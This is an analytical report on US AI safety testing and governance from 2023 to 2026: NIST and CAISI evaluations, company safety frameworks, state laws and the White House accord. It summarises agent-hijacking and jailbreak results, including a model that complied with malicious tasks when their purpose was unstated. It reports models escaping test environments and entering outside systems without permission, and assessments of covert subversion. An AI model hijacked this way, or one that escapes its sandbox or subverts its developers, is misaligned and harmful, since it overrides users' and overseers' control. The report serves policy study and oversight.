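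Developers of these models had to report the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. In the meantime, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. This list doesn't include discrimination, although the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

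The 2023 executive order required developers to report any tests they ran but did not require them to run any. A developer that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report and broke no rule. The order set no passing standard for these tests and gave nobody the power to stop a release because of a bad result. NIST's guidance on misuse came too late to change much, since NIST was still circulating a second draft in January 2025, the month Biden left office.

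The order did lead to mandatory testing for discrimination, but only in the government's own use of AI. It told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, to set minimum practices for that use. The office's March 2024 memo required agencies to check systems that affect people's rights for unequal effects on different groups, and to stop using a system if they could not adequately reduce the risk. No company faced a consequence this strict over biological weapons. The memo is still a poor example of how defining safety can strengthen testing, because it put discrimination under AI that affects rights, a separate category from AI that affects safety. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with one that still requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use.

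### Safety as one trait among seven

NIST had already separated these ideas in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The NIST framework defines "safe" much as engineers do, in terms of danger to people, property and the environment. A hiring program that marks down women would therefore fail on fairness but might still be safe. NIST asked organisations to consider both traits, so its list covered bias without classing it as a safety problem. The framework also warns that the traits it lists can conflict, for instance when a technique that protects privacy makes a system less accurate.

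The framework describes how organisations should identify, measure and manage their risks, but it sets no pass marks and leaves each organisation or its regulators to decide how much risk is tolerable. In July 2024, NIST published the companion guide for generative AI that Biden's order required. The guide takes the same approach to 12 risks, including weapons information and harmful bias, so a company could follow both documents carefully and still release a model with any level of those risks.

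### Repeal and a new name

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. A later order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The institute survived, as did its August 2024 voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but NIST changed what it wanted from outside researchers. Will Knight's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (Wired, March 2025) reported that NIST had sent a new research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other bodies. The agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and it gave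 priority to reducing ideological bias. The earlier version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. The new agreement therefore removed both safety and fairness from the expected skills, although NIST's own framework had treated them separately.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The new centre would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main contact in government for testing, according to a staff presentation by NIST (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That was a fair description of the tests for cyber and biological misuse, but it left out CAISI's new duties to compare American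 systems with "adversary" ones, track the adoption of foreign AI and look for foreign influence.

These additions make CAISI a poor test of the dilution claim. The government removed some items from the institute's list and added others, so staff time no longer spent on fairness could have gone to measuring the popularity of Chinese models.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first major evaluation under its new name shows what the revised list meant in practice. Published on 30 September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

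The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on nearly every performance benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. In a later report on another Chinese model, NIST gives the scores on two sets of hacking tasks for six of the seven models:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
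| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The size of the American lead depends heavily on which American model is compared. On Cybench, GPT-5 is 33.5 points ahead of V3.1, but Opus 4 is only about seven points ahead.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by reading and sending email, and an attacker can hide instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, and R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

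In another benchmark, CAISI tested the models for propaganda with 190 open-ended political questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

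The jailbreak result is the most useful to a buyer because it includes both rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know which. The propaganda comparison counts official Chinese narratives but not American ones. None of the headline findings concerns discrimination, users' wellbeing or loss of control.

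Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had set no level of hijacking or propaganda above which a model counted as dangerous, so this was Lutnick's own judgement rather than the result of a failed test. Comparing a model with a competitor is also a weak test of safety, because the competitor might be unsafe too.

Even so, a policy document clearly led to this evaluation. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI published an evaluation ten weeks later, and NIST cites the plan as the reason. The plan presented the matter as one of security and national competition, so the case supports a looser version of the strengthening claim, in which naming a concern and assigning it to a tester produces a test whether or not anyone calls it a safety concern.

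### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The hacking scores and the hijacking rates both come under "cybersecurity", but they measure different things. The hacking benchmarks measure how well a model can attack other people's computers. The hijacking rates measure how often attacks on an AI system succeed, and the first victim of those attacks is usually the person who relies on the system. A model might resist every hijacking attempt and still be very good at hacking. DeepSeek's models, by contrast, were easy to hijack and comparatively poor at hacking.

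Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to describe how they protected their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also had to report tests of whether the model could find and exploit flaws in other software. The order also called for pilot projects that would use AI to find and repair weaknesses in government systems, which takes much the same skill as attacking them.

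A high score on a hacking benchmark can count as a danger or a success, depending on the document. In Biden's order, the ability to automate cyberattacks is part of the definition of a dangerous model. NIST's release on DeepSeek lists the same ability under performance and presents the American lead as a success. Anyone setting a pass mark would first have to decide whether models should score above it or below it.

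CAISI has since separated the measurements more carefully. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, reports them in different chapters. To measure cyber capabilities, CAISI asked the model to build attacks from 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. To test agent security, CAISI planted hijacking instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but attacks that an automated system refined for each model succeeded sooner on it than on closed American models.

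A third chapter, on safeguards, connects the two meanings, because someone who jailbreaks a model attacks it in order to misuse it. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without saying that the purpose was criminal, it never refused. The first set alone would have made the safeguards look fairly good. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

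Even careful analysts confuse attacks on AI with attacks made with AI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security, and gives protecting AI from cyberattacks as its example of security. But the order it is explaining, which Trump signed in June 2026, ranks models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", which concerns attacks made with AI. Biden's order had already treated such attacks as a matter of both safety and security.

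### A second meaning of bias

The meaning of "bias" changed over the same period. In Biden's order and NIST's framework, the main worry is a system that treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex, while in Trump's orders, bias means a political slant. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a July 2025 order as preventing the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

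That order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements that the user has not asked for. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and one of the failures it cites is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A correction for racial or gender bias could therefore count as ideological bias. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model, but the order specifies no test or score.

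OpenAI published a test that October in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the wording for each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: voicing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

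Anthropic took a different approach in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as arguing for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a pair as even-handed if the two answers were equally thorough and helpful, and counted refusals and acknowledgements of opposing views separately. It graded 94% of pairs as even-handed for Sonnet 4.5 itself, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

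The percentages from the two companies are not comparable. A model that flatters liberals and conservatives equally might do well on Anthropic's test but would score lower on OpenAI's for amplifying both. Each developer wrote the questions and used its own model as the main judge, although Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a judge and found that its ratings mostly matched. Neither company said what score would be good enough. Neither test would have caught the fault that Britain's institute found in its career experiment, where a model steered teenagers from poorer families away from diplomacy, because a model could do that regardless of the family's politics.

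The order preceded these tests, and both companies were selling to the government, so they had a commercial reason to show neutrality. But neither gave the order as its reason, and both had older motives. OpenAI's published rules for its models already called for objectivity in February 2025, and Anthropic had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024. No contract yet required the tests, because the Office of Management and Budget did not issue its guidance on the order until December. The order may well have affected the timing of the tests and the decision to publish them. But the strengthening claim requires that the tests would not have existed without the order, and the evidence does not show this.

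### CAISI in 2026

In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply models with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Under another agreement, with the agency that handles much federal purchasing, CAISI can help evaluate models when the government buys them.

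Many of the evaluations CAISI published that year were of Chinese models. In April it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST's scores suggest that the size of the gap depends on the choice of benchmark. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one public set of mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private.

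The centre's current mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This names two of the three dangers that defined a dual-use model in 2023 and omits the third, escape from human control, although "such as" leaves room for it. The mission does not mention fairness or privacy. The centre's longer name follows an order of 29 September 2026 that told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies had still not done so by December.

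CAISI cannot compel anyone to submit a model, and it is no longer the main judge of the most advanced cyber capabilities. Under the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), government agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models exceed the threshold. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. The scheme is voluntary, and the order prohibits using it to create a licensing requirement.

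This threshold is the closest thing to a numerical limit in federal AI testing. A model that exceeds it becomes eligible for early government access, but the order requires no fix and no delay beyond those 30 days. The government has acted more forcefully outside this scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

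Outsiders cannot check the threshold. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes having federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models. That would help catch errors, but the public still could not judge whether the threshold was sensible.

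CAISI's own independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. An Associated Press story in November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), said that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that the centre had no permanent leader by then and had stopped publishing its research. However, on 24 November the centre issued *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do without it, and invited comments until February 2027.

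## Company pledges and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Neither CAISI nor Britain's institute can force a developer to submit a model, so the companies that build frontier models also do most of the testing. Their promises partly determine what they test for. Leading developers made joint promises in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026, and most of them wrote their own policies in between. The 2026 list of risks drops bias, which was on the 2023 list, and adds models that break into computer systems without being instructed to.

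### The 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. The first was to red-team new models, using both their own staff and outsiders. The companies promised to pay particular attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to build;
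- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical equipment;
- a model's ability to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The pledges therefore gave bias the same standing as biological weapons. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its effects on fairness and bias, and to prioritize research on societal risks. The pledges covered only models more powerful than any then available. They also set no pass mark, so a company could red-team a model, find extensive bias, report it briefly and still release the model without breaking its pledge.

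Bias soon lost this standing, because the reporting duty in Biden's executive order that October left discrimination out.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and the thresholds had to be clear enough to tell whether a model had crossed them. Companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Societal risks remained in the commitments only as a recommended subject for research.

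Unlike the White House pledges, the Seoul text included something like a pass mark and a consequence for missing it. But each company decided for itself which risks were severe and where to set the thresholds.

A stricter duty over a shorter list fits the dilution claim, but the order of events makes this weak evidence. The longer list in the White House pledges had not stopped Anthropic from publishing a framework of this kind in September 2023, or OpenAI from doing so that December, while both were still bound by those pledges.

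### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with categories of risk. For each category, the company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether the model has it, and states what safeguards it will put in place if it does.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. Anthropic tests for this with expert questions, longer tasks, and trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Reaching the threshold triggers the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which include protection of the model's weights against theft and filters against misuse. Anthropic first applied these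 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model had reached the threshold.

A high score on such a test therefore doesn't usually block a release. The release then depends on the safeguards, which also need a pass mark. Without one, a company can add a filter that stops half of all dangerous requests and report that it has followed its policy.

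Most thresholds depend on imprecise words such as "significantly" or "meaningful", but some are fairly precise. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a model that lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

The three best-known frameworks covered these categories in their 2025 versions:

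| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Under investigation | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that evades oversight | Research only | No separate threshold | Exploratory threshold |
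| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Threshold |
| Bias, job losses | None | None | None |

Anthropic issued a third version of its policy in February 2026. The table shows that the companies agreed on much in 2025, mainly biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. They disagreed most clearly about manipulation.

### Persuasion, in and out

OpenAI's first framework, published as a trial version in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy and persuasion. A medium rating for persuasion meant that a model's output was about as convincing as ordinary human writing, such as a news article. A critical rating meant that the model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o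 medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its safety framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Under the new framework, OpenAI would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with older technology), and either instantaneous or irremediable.

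OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria persuasion failed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap generally for the categories OpenAI excludes. Persuasion probably did not fail on measurability, since OpenAI had already been rating models for it and Britain's institute later measured it in trials. It more likely failed the last criterion, because propaganda tends to work slowly and people can change their minds back. The change moved the check from before a release to after it, so any influence campaign an investigator finds is already running.

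Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm. This is narrower than OpenAI's old persuasion category, which began with content as persuasive as a news article. Anthropic had also considered persuasion, but judged that nobody yet understood it well enough to justify a commitment.

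In autumn 2025, an unusually manipulative model could have triggered extra safeguards under Google's framework but not under those of the other two companies. The EU's Code of Practice, which all three signed, separately requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. That requirement may have encouraged Google to change its framework, but it can't explain why only Google did so.

More or stricter testing of OpenAI's remaining categories after it removed persuasion would support the dilution claim. The new framework did add detail on safeguards, but OpenAI rewrote the whole document at once, and no evidence links this improvement to the removal of persuasion.

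### Marking the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Their 65 criteria come from a scheme based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

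| Part of the process | Best company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion. That company would score three times the median, so the immaturity of the science can't fully explain the industry's low scores. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

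The study's ranking of companies is less reliable than its finding that nearly all twelve frameworks share some weaknesses, which no plausible change in the marking would remove. Stelling and colleagues marked only what the frameworks promise, so a careful company that writes little down scores badly. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at wider practice, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

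The frameworks lack any method for discovering new kinds of risk, and every company scored 10% or less on this. For loss of control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do, and the median score for measures against it was 6%. No company states a risk tolerance as engineers would, by combining a probability with a severity, and none scored above 10% for measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest a jailbreak success rate below 1% as one possible limit.

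They also found escape clauses, such as one in Anthropic's 2025 policy that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

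A company can also drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, without the report on test results that it had promised. In August it published a final framework that left out the capability thresholds.

These findings are evidence against the view that broad definitions of safety are the main reason testing is weak. Nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four areas of risk. None of the twelve has to weigh cyberattacks against biased hiring in its framework, yet the frameworks still give no numbers for their safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about missing thresholds applies as much to these narrow frameworks as it would to broad ones.

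### California and New York

California turned the framework into a legal duty with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

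- The model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement excludes many harms. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users in separate incidents, the deaths would exceed the law's threshold but would not count as a catastrophe. A hiring program that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not count either.

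SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

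The law does not prescribe any tests. Developers choose their own methods and thresholds, and no official can refuse permission for a release. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for a false or missing disclosure, or for failing to follow its published framework. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law might give companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

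New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The prohibition would have given a bad test result a legal consequence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition and follows California's definition of catastrophic risk and its emphasis on disclosure. A new state office will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires no particular test.

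The legal figures are much lower than some of the companies' own:

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |

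An accident that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Both definitions specify the size of the harm but not its likelihood. Starr's limit for nuclear power, by contrast, was an annual death rate. Neither state has decided what chance of 50 deaths is acceptable, and no company has published such a figure.

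SB 53 supports part of the strengthening claim. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older policy. The law plausibly prompted this document, but showing strengthening in the full sense would require a new test.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

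This last power would make the definition of danger far more important than it is in California, where a developer that finds a catastrophic risk mainly has to write about it. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would therefore have to show why a particular model was dangerous without a fixed standard to point to. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and officials would need a test that every such model could pass or fail.

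The SAFE AI Act takes the broadest view of loss of control. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The second provision treats the speed of progress as a risk in itself, and testing a single finished model cannot measure that speed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could observe progress as it happens.

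### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, and one page is for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

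Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to build. The first is a set of internal controls, which must monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether a model acts as its developers intend) during training and use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". These controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same. The fourth is an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

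The accord's list of harms is shorter than the one in the 2023 pledges. It omits discrimination, and it also omits radiological weapons, though the word "like" would allow a company to include them. The main addition is the clause on unintended access, which Mascellino links to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents in which models got beyond the limits of a test.

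The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

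| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for building technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors, who would check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

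No deadline requires an auditor to finish anything.

### What the auditors will check

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire the auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended. These jobs are different because a company's controls might all work as intended while its model has a dangerous ability that they were never meant to detect.

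Neither text defines "model safety". The statement mentions monitoring alignment around "critical areas" so that models do not access systems in unexpected ways, which fits the September list. Read with the accord, the phrase appears to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that act outside their instructions. An auditor could ignore a model's effect on lonely users or job applicants and still meet the accord's requirements.

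Both texts also leave the auditor without an external standard like the accounting rules used to check a company's books. Under the accord, each company will write its own minimum standards, and it has until a month after hiring the auditor to do so. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually solve this problem. Rubio-Licht reported in September that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

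Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, also points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A firm that helped design a company's controls might be hired to judge them, or might accept a scope that excludes the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the auditors' work.

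Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would bring it business and might keep out unaccredited competitors. The objection is still sound, because it rests on what the accord leaves out. But the proposed rules would not supply the missing standard. If a company's internal standard is weak, even a well-qualified and independent auditor can only report whether the company meets it.

People also disagree about which evaluators count as independent. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose members have long worked on catastrophic risks from AI. These critics worry about evaluators being too close to one another, rather than too close to developers, which is Desai's concern. Both problems are harder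 to avoid because few people can do the work. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that even these people struggle to keep pace because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI gave an early indication of what such checks may involve on 16 November 2026. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

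Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

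These claims are more useful than most of the thresholds in the safety frameworks because evidence could clearly contradict them. A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. But the terms do not commit OpenAI to any particular response if that happens.

METR, an independent evaluator, will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will be less independent and will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement resembles contract work.

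The assessors face restrictions on what they may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and considers what they will investigate valuable.

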